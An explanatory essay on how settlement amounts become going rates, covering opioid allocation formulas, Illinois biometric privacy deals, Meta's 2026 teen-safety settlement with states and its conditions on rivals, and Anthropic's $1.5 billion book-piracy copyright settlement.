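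A formula also replaced much of the bargaining between states. Mississippi had negotiated a share of the tobacco money well above its share of the population. The opioid formula sets each state's percentage from four measures: population, overdose deaths, opioid shipments, and the number of residents with a substance use disorder. States with more deaths and shipments relative to their population therefore tend to get more per resident. Ohio has 3.6% of the population, but its maximum share of the five deals from 2022 is between 4.1% and 4.7%, based on a fact sheet from OneOhio (2023), the foundation that handles much of the state's money. Tennessee's state and local governments expect more than $1.2 billion from all their opioid settlements, according to the Sycamore Institute's *Opioid Settlement Funds in Tennessee*. That is at least $174 per resident, compared with about $118 in California.

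Because data set each state's percentage, a state could not argue that it should get more because its neighbour had, and the companies only had to agree on a national total. This removed one way that the price for one state might have affected the price for the next.

Settlement payments are arriving roughly as planned. The distributors had paid about $4.95 billion by late November 2025, according to BrownGreer's *Distributor Settlement Dashboard* (2025), and Johnson & Johnson had paid about $2.58 billion by 1 May 2026, just over half of its maximum. All the opioid settlements now total more than $50 billion.

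However, a government can meet the spending rules without increasing funding for treatment if it uses settlement money for a programme it already runs and moves its own money elsewhere. The Network for Public Health Law's *Supplantation in the Context of Opioid Settlement Funds* (2024) reports that Blair County, Pennsylvania, spent about $320,000 of its settlement money on a drug court that it had funded from other sources for more than two decades.

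## How did privacy claims acquire a usual price?

Tobacco and opioid claimants were mostly governments with very different losses, so it is hard to tell whether any two got the same price for the same harm. Privacy cases are a better test because thousands or millions of people have nearly identical claims, and dividing a settlement by their number gives a price per person. Negotiators also have little to go on except the law and earlier deals, since nobody knows what a scan of a face is worth.

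By that measure, the best-known cases have no single price. Under one Illinois law, companies agreed to pay from less than $1 to about $93 for each resident whose face they had allegedly scanned. Workplace fingerprint claims show the clearest sign of a usual price, and the legislature probably did more to set it than any earlier settlement.

### A fixed sum per violation

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people in writing and get their consent before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the face, hand or eye. People whose data it takes without consent can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, plus their lawyers' fees. Because the statute sets these damages, both sides know *D* in the settlement range before they start bargaining.

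### Facebook's first offer was too low

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned the faces in uploaded photographs to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, and an appeal court upheld their right to sue as a class. Courthouse News reports that Facebook agreed in January 2020 to pay $550 million, but that Judge James Donato found the deal inadequate. He worried about an "unduly steep discount on statutory damages", according to Orrick's *Court approves $650 million biometric privacy class action settlement* (2021). He also thought the deal would barely change what Facebook did and that its release was too broad. The release covered Instagram and WhatsApp, which had not used the feature.

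Facebook added $100 million, and Donato approved the new deal in February 2021. The increase raised the settlement from about $79 to $93 for each of roughly seven million class members. At $1,000 each, the lowest full award would in theory have been $7 billion, and the settlement was worth about 9% of that. Ignoring trial costs and risk aversion, a claimant with a 9% chance of winning would accept a settlement of this size.

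Two objectors put the chance at 15% or more and the claims at about $1.88 billion. Judge Donato, in the order approving the deal in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), called their 15% a "number pulled out of thin air". He refused to put any percentage on the case. Instead he listed what a jury would have had to decide: whether the law reached servers outside Illinois, whether the software scanned the geometry of a face or only used photographs, which the law exempts, and whether users had consented. He also said courts might not let a multi-billion-dollar award stand if it was out of all proportion to the harm. If they would not, the realistic value of *D* was below $7 billion, and the settlement implied a better chance of winning than 9%.

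Donato wrote that the payment "sets a new high bar for privacy-related settlements", according to IAPP's *Facebook's $650M BIPA settlement a make-or-break moment*. If later companies had treated it as the usual price, they would have paid about $93 per person.

### What the next companies paid

The table compares Facebook with three other companies that faced claims over face scans. TikTok denied collecting them. Google's case concerned Google Photos, which grouped pictures by the faces in them. Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and sells a search engine that identifies people from their faces. The claimants in its case accepted a stake in the company. The trial judge valued the stake at $51.75 million and approved the deal, but an appeal court has since overturned her approval.

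Facebook's claim count of 1,571,608 forms comes from TheWrap's *Facebook Reaches $650 Million Settlement in Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. TikTok's figures come from the Northern District of Illinois' *In re TikTok, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022), and Google's from Camarillo (2023), in *Illinois Google users to receive about $95*. For Clearview, the table uses the claims estimate in the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* and counts the whole US population as class members, because the class included almost anyone with a photograph online.

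| Company | Total | Class members | Total per class member | Claimants | Total per claimant | Payment to each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $650 million | 7 million | $93 | 1.57 million | $414 | At least $345 |
| TikTok | $92 million | 89 million | $1.03 | 1.22 million | $76 | $27, or $163 in Illinois |
| Google | $100 million | Unknown | Unknown | 687,000 | $146 | About $95 |
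| Clearview | $51.75 million | Up to 331 million | $0.16 or more | 65,000–125,000 | $414–$796 | Nothing so far |

The widely reported payment to each claimant mostly reflects how many people file. About 22% of Facebook's class claimed, more than twice the 9% median that the FTC staff found in consumer settlements. If only 9% had claimed, each would have received about $880, and Facebook would have paid the same total. In the Google settlement, the claimants' lawyers expected payments of $200 to $400, but the figure fell to $95 after a second check found many more valid claims.

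The total per class member is a better measure of what the company paid for the harm. But it still mixes strong and weak claims, because TikTok's and Clearview's classes covered the whole country and only Illinois residents could use the Illinois law. TikTok's deal gave each Illinois claimant six shares and everyone else one. IAPP's *TikTok settlement highlights power of privacy class actions to shape U.S. protections* calculates that if every class member had claimed, an Illinois user would have received $5.75 and anyone else 96 cents. Clearview's deal gave ten shares to each Illinois resident, five to each resident of California, New York and Virginia, and one to everyone else. If the entire population had claimed, an Illinois resident's ten shares would have been worth about 72 cents.

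For an Illinois resident, the price before fees was $93 from Facebook, $5.75 from TikTok and 72 cents from Clearview. Google's rate can't be calculated without its class size, but if the class was as large as Facebook's, Google paid about $14 per person. TikTok's rate rises to $33 per Illinois user if it is based on claims filed, because Illinois users claimed far more often than others and received about half the fund. That is still about a third of Facebook's rate.

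TikTok did not pay Facebook's rate, even though it had reasons to pay well. It reached its deal in August 2020, seven months after Facebook's first agreement. A week earlier, a presidential order had given its owner 45 days to sell the American business, and a buyer would not have wanted the lawsuits. At Facebook's final rate, TikTok would have paid $130 million for its 1.4 million Illinois users alone, but it settled with 89 million people for $92 million.

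### Judges chose among the earlier figures

One objector, Dennis Litteken, asked the judge in the TikTok case to use Facebook's settlement of $93.14 per class member as the benchmark. Judge John Lee refused, calling that case "a poor comparator". Facebook had admitted using software that recognised faces, and its users had won several court rulings before it settled. TikTok's users had agreed to terms of service that required them to take disputes to private arbitration individually. If TikTok had enforced that clause, their claims would have been almost worthless. These differences are good reasons for a lower price, so the gap between two settlements under the same law doesn't prove that Facebook's had no influence on TikTok's.

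Lee then compared the deal favourably with smaller ones. Earlier privacy settlements had paid $15 a claim to Facebook users whose likenesses had appeared in advertisements, $16.50 a claim to owners of Vizio televisions, and $41.17 a claim in a case under the Illinois law against Jumio, which verifies people's identities. Next to those, $27 and $163 look respectable. But TikTok's $163 per claimant is less than the matching Facebook figure of $345 or more. Facebook's $93 is lower only because it is an average over everyone in the class, including the 78% who never claimed.

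The Clearview judge used yet another measure, the settlement's share of the company's value. She noted that Facebook, TikTok and Snap had each settled for less than 1% of their value and Google for about 0.01%, whereas Clearview's claimants would get 23%. By that measure, Clearview's settlement was by far the most generous of the five, though it was worth 16 cents a person.

On appeal, Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, found the value of the stake "commensurate with" the same four deals, allowing for differences in resources and class size. The judges did consult earlier settlements, as the norms route predicts, but those settlements ranged from Snap's $35 million to Facebook's $650 million, so the comparison could only rule out extremes.

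Hamilton also thought the Facebook settlement had given Clearview's opponents strong reason to think the Illinois law could bring its residents substantial relief. In his view, the lawyers should therefore have realized that the interests of Illinois residents conflicted with everyone else's. The first big payment showed later claimants that the law was worth suing under, but not how much they would get.

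### Clearview could not pay in cash

The claimants against Clearview asked for a large cash payment in 2022, and the talks failed because the company did not have the money. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". In a bankruptcy, lenders with rights over its technology would also have been paid before the class. As with Purdue, the defendant's wealth limited what claimants could recover, whatever their claims were worth.

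The two sides tried again in 2023 and agreed on a payment equal to 23% of the company. Claimants would get money if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell their stake, or demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court approved the deal. The payment therefore depended on Clearview's success, and the people who had sued to stop its face searches would get twice as much if selling more of them doubled the company's value.

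Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that giving class members a stake in the company made them endorse the conduct they had called unlawful. Another objector told the trial judge, "I want the bad behavior to be stopped". The appeal court did not accept that a stake was unfair in itself. It reasoned that an uncertain share of a working company could be better than a claim on a failed one, because the alternative was probably bankruptcy.

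The court overturned the approval in July 2026 for a different reason, which was that everyone who had agreed to the deal on the class's behalf was from one of the four favoured states. Nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get a single share. All eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others. The parties can negotiate again and don't have to keep the 23%.

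### From one payment per scan to one per person

Lawmakers and courts have changed the potential award much more than any settlement has. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a company breaks the law every time it scans someone without consent. A worker who clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for four years is scanned 2,000 times, which comes to $2 million at $1,000 per scan. An employer with 500 such workers could owe $1 billion, so even a 1% chance of losing has an expected cost of $10 million.

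The court left some doubt about whether judges had to award the full sum, and invited the legislature to clarify its intentions. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The possible award against the employer fell from $1 billion to $500,000. Before the amendment, even a 1% chance of losing had an expected cost of $10 million, 20 times the new award.

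The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already filed, and several trial judges decided it did not. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court overruled them in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, ending what McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026) calls "astronomical exposure" in pending cases. Reed Smith's *The Clay decision* puts the new limits at $1,000 per person for negligence and $5,000 for intentional violations.

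A settlement from the three years between the two rulings is therefore a poor guide to what a claim is worth now, because the amount may reflect the risk of a per-scan award that no federal court in Illinois would now give. The Facebook, TikTok and Google deals all came before the 2023 ruling. Clearview's negotiators agreed on terms that year, when the theoretical award was highest, but the company's lack of money kept the price low.

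Two workplace deals from autumn 2026 suggest what a claim is worth under the amended law. Levine (2026), in *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement*, estimates $964.48 for each claimant who used a hand or fingerprint timeclock at a logistics company. Levine (2026), in *ZK Technology BIPA Settlement*, reports a $635,160 fund for airport ground workers and estimates $800 to $2,000 for each claimant. Both estimates are close to the statutory $1,000, as we would expect if the parties had used that sum as a focal point. But two deals are a small sample. The estimates are also per claimant, so the cost per worker will be lower wherever some workers don't claim.

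Workplace claims are also easier to price than claims against a social network, because an employer knows who its workers are and may have only a few hundred of them. It can afford to pay each one nearly the full $1,000, whereas the same rate would have cost Facebook $7 billion. Companies that scanned more people were likely to pay a smaller share of the statutory sum to each person.

### Outside Illinois

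Settlements usually pay far less per person when no law sets a sum for each person. Facebook paid $725 million to settle claims by its American users over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained their data. Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *Final Approval Granted in $725 Million Facebook Cambridge Analytica* (2023) calls it the largest recovery in any data-privacy class action, but it was only 12% more than Facebook had paid to users in Illinois, which has 4% of the country's population.

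Some class members get nothing. In August 2026 a divided appeal court upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's collection of location data, with all the money going to lawyers and outside organisations. The court accepted that paying every class member would be "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*. Deals over routine web tracking are smaller. Law360's *LA Times Gets OK For $3.85M Privacy Deal With Web Visitors* reports the June 2026 approval of a settlement with readers whose internet addresses the newspaper's trackers had collected.

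A regulator doesn't have to divide a payment among a class, and it can ask for something other than money. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, fined Clearview and ordered it to delete data. Clearview is contesting the fine and says the deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). If it did, the order would cost Clearview's owners far more than the 23% stake they offered the American class.

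### A predictable cost, or a reason to change the product?

A company could see these settlements as a small, predictable expense. Google's settlement cost about one ten-thousandth of the company's value, and TikTok's cost about a dollar per user. The 2024 amendment makes the worst case easier to calculate, because an employer can now multiply its headcount by $1,000 or $5,000 and compare the result with what the timeclocks save. These figures alone don't show whether companies accept more harm once they know the price.

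Some of these cases did change products. Facebook agreed to switch face recognition off by default for users who had not consented, and its product manager testified that the change would be global. Facebook also had to delete the face templates of class members who didn't give fresh consent. In 2022, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) settled a separate case against Clearview, which permanently barred the company from giving private businesses access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* adds that Facebook had announced it would cut back face recognition nationwide.

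Most of that evidence concerns the terms of the deals, and the size of the payment may have mattered less. Facebook strengthened its commitments after Donato rejected the first version. Clearview lost its private customers through the ACLU's case, while its $51.75 million class deal put no new limits on its business. TikTok promised not to collect biometric or location data through its app unless it disclosed this in its privacy policy.

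Clearview's later conduct has also responded more to legislation than to lawsuits. It has extended its opt-out programme, or stopped doing business, in other states where a new biometric privacy law required it to. California and Virginia residents can now opt out. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but the state's residents still could not opt out when the appeal court ruled the following month.

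## How does Meta's 2026 settlement over teenagers try to bind its rivals?

In the privacy cases, each company settled on its own terms, and TikTok paid far less than Facebook. When Facebook's owner, Meta, settled with nearly every US state in August 2026 over harm to teenagers, it tried to set terms for its competitors too. It promised the states about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, accept similar duties and make comparable payments. Those companies did not sign the deal, but it gives the states a reason to pursue them. Since then, YouTube has refused to join, and TikTok has settled with Alabama on terms that partly copy Meta's.

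### Two verdicts and a trial

By May 2026 about 5,700 suits against social media companies were pending in California's state and federal courts, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). A federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The states avoided that law by suing over product design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and over Meta's public statements about safety.

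TikTok and Snap settled just before the first trial, in Los Angeles. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, went to trial and lost. In March the jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Rossini (2026) reports in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. Meta is appealing the verdict.

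In the same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal theory that governments also used against opioid companies. Meta is challenging those judgments too.

Breathitt County, a small school district in Kentucky, brought the next test case. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled first, and Meta followed in May, about three weeks before the trial date, according to Claims Journal. Meta's settlement was $9 million, Snap's and TikTok's were $8 million each, and YouTube's was just over $2 million, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the NE Herald. Snap is much smaller than TikTok, so they seem to have coordinated on one figure, though they settled at the same time and may have bargained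 together. About 1,200 other districts have similar suits. Settling those at Breathitt's total of about $27 million each would cost the companies about $32 billion, but that total probably included a premium for avoiding the first school trial.

The states' own trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as claimants. In June the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to dismiss their claims. She had also ruled that Meta had not met the parental-consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied. The four states sought roughly $200 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely if not impossible. Meta settled in the trial's second week,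 after the jury had heard from two whistleblowers and the head of Instagram had begun to testify.

### What Meta agreed to

On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, about $12.1 billion of it guaranteed. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, while Florida and New Mexico stayed out. Officials' totals differ slightly. Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion, apparently including Texas, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

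Teenagers now get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and by default they can't use either app between midnight and 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt from these time limits. Meta must also hide like counts by default, offer a non-personalised feed, and get better at detecting users' ages. An independent auditor will check compliance for five years. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block last only five unless Meta's rivals join.

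Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion for the deal. At 5% interest, that is roughly the present value of ten equal payments totalling $12.7 billion. So the company seems to have counted only the guaranteed money, which suggests it did not consider the extra payment likely.

### The clauses that reach beyond Meta

If the rivals accept equivalent duties, Meta must tighten its own limits. The night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would fall to one hour for each app. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the total across Meta's apps would stay at two hours, so the new daily limit would affect only teenagers who spend more than an hour on a single app.

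*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes three ways a rival can satisfy this condition. It can enter a settlement or consent decree substantially similar to Meta's, become subject to a state or federal law that imposes equivalent duties, or adopt those duties voluntarily and have its compliance verified. A law that covered only some of the duties would not be enough. New York's rules for teenagers' feeds, which take effect on 25 January 2027, restrict personalised feeds and night-time notifications but set no daily time limit.

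Meta's extra payment also depends on what its rivals pay. Meta says half of it depends on YouTube paying the states about $5.3 billion, and the other half on TikTok paying the same amount. Connecticut's attorney general said the condition also covers Snap. A law or a voluntary change would therefore probably tighten Meta's limits without triggering the extra payment.

The condition could make $5.3 billion a focal point for the next deal. Suppose YouTube has already met its part, and TikTok offers the states $5.3 billion. Accepting would also release $2.65 billion from Meta, so the offer is worth $7.95 billion to the states. If they expected a trial to bring them $7 billion after costs, they would do better to accept. Accepting $5.2 billion would release nothing from Meta, so the states have a strong reason to insist on the last $100 million. Accepting $5.4 billion would release the same $2.65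 billion as accepting $5.3 billion.

The settlement gives both Meta and the states most-favoured-nation protection. If Meta agrees to stricter terms with any of the states, the others get them within 30 days. If a state settles comparable claims with another platform on terms more favourable to that platform, it must adjust its deal with Meta to match. This makes a state reluctant to accept less from TikTok or YouTube, because it would have to give Meta the same concession, whereas the tobacco clauses made the companies reluctant to pay later claimants more.

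The condition can also lapse if a new competitor appears. An app counts as one if it works like the existing platforms and has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, for four months in a row. Without this rule, Meta could face the tightest limits while teenagers moved to an app that had none.

### Was $12 billion a low price?

Rossini calculates that $17 billion over ten years is roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue. It is also about 1% of the company's market value. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, said the payment was too small to change how Meta treats young people.

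The guaranteed $12.1 billion, shared among 47 states, is about 6% of the $200 billion that the four states reportedly sought. New Mexico's judgments offer a better comparison, because a maximum penalty is a poor measure of what a court would award, as it was when Facebook's Illinois users could in theory have claimed $7 billion. The New Mexico judgments come to $942 million, or about $445 for each resident counted in the 2020 census. The settlement guarantees the participating states and territories about $43 per resident and could pay them up to $61. At New Mexico's rate, their claims would have cost Meta about $125 billion. Ignoring trial costs and risk aversion, a claimant with a 10% chance of winning that much would accept the guaranteed sum. Meta had just lost two jury trials, so 10% looks low, unless appeal courts are likely to cut the New Mexico awards.

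New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also thinks he won stronger protections in court. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that these include a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. Torrez still called the national settlement "real progress". His protections cover only New Mexico, and Meta is challenging them in court. In April, it threatened to withdraw its apps from the state rather than comply.

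The gap between what states got by settling and by going to trial widened in October. Most of the states that settled over teenagers had also given up their claims over the Cambridge Analytica affair, for a combined $459 million. New Mexico kept its claims, and on 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay it $25 billion, 54 times that total, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). The other states can't reopen their deals because of the award, and the most-favoured-nation term probably doesn't help them either, since it covers terms that Meta agrees to and not ones that a court imposes.

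### Who gains if the rivals join?

Meta would owe $5.3 billion more if YouTube and TikTok joined the settlement, yet it published an open letter the day it settled, urging them to join. The extra payment would be about $530 million a year, or 0.3% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Time limits that apply only to Facebook and Instagram could cost Meta more than that if teenagers spend the time on TikTok instead.

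Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal could give Meta leverage over its competitors, and that if it worked it would become "something closer to a national baseline" for how platforms treat children. Both can happen at once, because teenagers are better protected if the limits apply on every app they use, and Meta is better off if its competitors bear the same costs. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, add that the deal leaves Meta's core business of recommending content largely intact.

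Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the conditional payment a bounty that a company pays officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. She also argues that such deals let states obtain restrictions on speech that the First Amendment would stop them from passing as laws. The people affected, including teenagers, have little chance to object. Calvert reports a similar criticism, that the settlement amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". If these critics are right about the law, a rival has good reason to refuse these limits, since a court might not impose them after a trial. The First Amendment could also block laws that would satisfy Meta's condition.

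Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, contrasts the clause with the 1998 tobacco agreement, under which payments fall when outsiders gain market share. But both mechanisms give states less money while competitors stay outside, and so a financial reason to bring those competitors in. The tobacco states could do that with their escrow laws. The states that settled with Meta have no such law ready, so for now they depend on suing or threatening to sue.

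### What the rivals have done

State officials immediately threatened Meta's rivals. Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." North Carolina's said the state would be "happy to take them to court", according to Axios' *Meta settlement gives social media its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, refused to join the settlement in September. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*, reports his argument that YouTube already lets parents limit their children's time on it. He may also think the price is too high. Meta wants YouTube to pay $30 for every $70 that Meta has guaranteed, which matches Google's 30% share of the Los Angeles damages, perhaps by chance. But in the Breathitt case YouTube paid less than a quarter of what Meta did. Unless YouTube joins or legislators act, Meta will not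 have to tighten its limits or pay the full amount.

TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September, just before a trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and prompts to take a break after 15 minutes, all of which are also in Meta's deal. Keller found that some passages are identical, though she considers TikTok's commitments weaker overall. If they are weaker, Meta may be able to ask Alabama for the same leniency. TikTok's two-hour limit is twice the one-hour limit that Meta says its rivals must adopt before it owes the extra money.

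Alabama will receive more from TikTok if enough other states also settle with the company, so the TikTok deal, too, gives the state's attorney general a reason to encourage further settlements. The table compares what Alabama gets from TikTok and Meta, using figures from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), the Alabama Daily News and Keller.

| Company | Guaranteed to Alabama | Conditional | Maximum | Maximum per resident |
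|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $117.1 million | $50.6 million, if its rivals join | About $168 million | $33 |
| TikTok | $116.2 million | $183.8 million, if enough states settle | $300 million | $60 |

Meta's and TikTok's guaranteed payments are within 1% of each other, although the companies and the evidence against them differ. We would expect this if Alabama and TikTok had used Meta's figure as a focal price. But the $300 million maximum is a round number, which suggests that the two sides may have agreed on the total and then divided it. Meta also pays over ten years, so if TikTok pays at once, its $116.2 million is worth roughly a quarter more than Meta's $117.1 million.

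TikTok guaranteed Alabama more than twice what the state would have received at the price Meta had set for TikTok. Alabama's part of a matching $5.3 billion payment would have been about $51 million. Some of the difference may be a premium for avoiding a trial, like the premium opioid distributors paid in Ohio. The copied wording is better evidence of influence than the amounts, because two companies could arrive at similar sums independently but are unlikely to write identical sentences.

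### A warning to AI companies

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers "on notice" that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to protect children. The states began investigating Meta in 2021, sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. They have moved faster against OpenAI. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed in October, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

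The states' October suits allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported that month. As in the suits against Meta, the states say that a company misled the public about a product whose design harmed young users. That claim lets them seek penalties without proving what each child lost.

The clauses in Meta's settlement don't cover chatbot companies. They name YouTube, TikTok and Snap, and a chatbot would probably not count as a new entrant unless it worked like a social media app. The settlement amount is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because the parties did not publish a price per child or per violation. New Mexico's judgment set a price of $5,000 per violation and included a rule about chatbots. Days before the Oakland trial began, Torrez was drafting state legislation to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots.

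## Has the first AI copyright settlement made $3,000 a book the going rate?

The first very large settlement by an AI company came in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for copying pirated books. That figure could easily become the going rate, because the law sets the same range of damages for every registered book and many AI developers face similar claims. But no later settlement is known to have used it, and the companies that settled later have kept the amounts secret. Other claimants have copied the piracy argument behind the deal.

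### How three authors' claims became 482,460

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use, which American law allows without the owner's permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup accepted part of that defence, as National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains. He ruled that training language models on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning it put the books to a new purpose. Buying printed books and scanning them for a research library was also fair use. Downloading millions of books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi and keeping them in a general-purpose library was not, so any trial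 would have been about the piracy.

On 17 July, less than four weeks later, Alsup certified a class of copyright owners, according to drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025). At the legal maximum of $150,000 a book, the class could in theory have won $72 billion, compared with at most $1.5 million for the three authors if they had owned ten books between them. Anthropic asked an appeal court to review the certification but agreed to settle in August, before the court had decided.

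The class covered far fewer books than Anthropic downloaded. A book counted only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN, and if its owner had registered the copyright in the United States within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Those rules let every class member seek statutory damages. They left 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million downloads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed on 20 July 2026. Spread over all seven million, the settlement comes to roughly $214 a book.

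### Four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum

Copyright law normally allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the copier had no reason to know it was illegal. The table shows each amount multiplied by the 482,460 works.

| Damages per work | Total for the class | The $1.5 billion settlement compared with that total |
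|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent copying) | $96 million | 16 times as much |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million | 4 times as much |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion | 2% |

Alsup described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases. If Anthropic had been certain that it would lose and that a jury would award $750 a book, a trial would have cost it $362 million plus legal fees. It settled for four times as much, so it must have feared a far larger award. Ignoring trial costs and risk aversion, $3,000 a book is the expected cost of a 10% chance of paying $30,000 a book, or a 2% chance of paying $150,000.

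Those chances look low for a company that had already lost its main defence on the piracy. But the appeal court might have overturned the class certification, and a verdict could have led to other appeals. Judges might also have rejected an award of tens of billions of dollars. On that point Martínez-Olguín quoted Judge Donato's approval of the Facebook settlement, applying his reasoning from a privacy case to copyright without adopting his price.

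Alsup also noted that $3,000 was about ten times the most that any book would have earned under the Google Books settlement, which another court rejected in 2011 because it released future claims. The comparison with that failed deal made this one look generous.

### Who gets the money

Unlike in the privacy cases, the payment per claimed book is close to what Anthropic paid per book in the settlement, because owners claimed most of the books. By April 2026 they had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%, about four times the share of Facebook's class that filed claims. None of the money goes back to Anthropic, so the owners of claimed books share what would have gone to the owners of unclaimed ones.

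Martínez-Olguín awarded the class's lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. The award is 3.75 times what their hours would have cost at their normal rates. After another $20.9 million for expenses, administration and the three named claimants, about $1.378 billion remains. *Anthropic Settlement Update*, from Writer Beware, a blog that watches the publishing industry for authors, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed work. The owners of a claimed book will therefore get slightly more after fees than the $3,109 Anthropic paid per eligible book.

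Many authors will get only half of the payment for their book. Where a publisher still holds the rights to a trade book, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,560 each. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. Authors who have recovered their rights, or who published their own books, keep the whole amount.

The first instalment was $2,203.56 a work, according to *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15*, a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. It went out in late November 2026, and the rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, due by September 2027. Two groups of lawyers have appealed over fees, and a class member has appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

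### What Anthropic bought

The release is narrow. Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, at every stage before a model produces output. They can still sue over what Claude writes, and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of books that aren't on the list gave up nothing.

The settlement also gave Anthropic no licence to use the books. It must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic said that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If so, the $3,000 a book was not payment for training those models.

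Anthropic's settlement did not cover its models' outputs or future training. A developer that wanted this much broader protection might have to pay more than $3,000 a book, or less if courts agree with Alsup that training needs no permission.

### An anchor for the industry, or a cheap way out?

Like any settlement, the deal doesn't legally require other AI companies to pay copyright owners, and even Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, because he sat in a trial court. But Justin Nelson, one of the lawyers for the class, said the deal "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners", according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic will pay authors $1.5 billion to settle AI copyright case*. Nelson had good reason to want other companies to believe this, since the class's lawyers also represent claimants against other AI developers.

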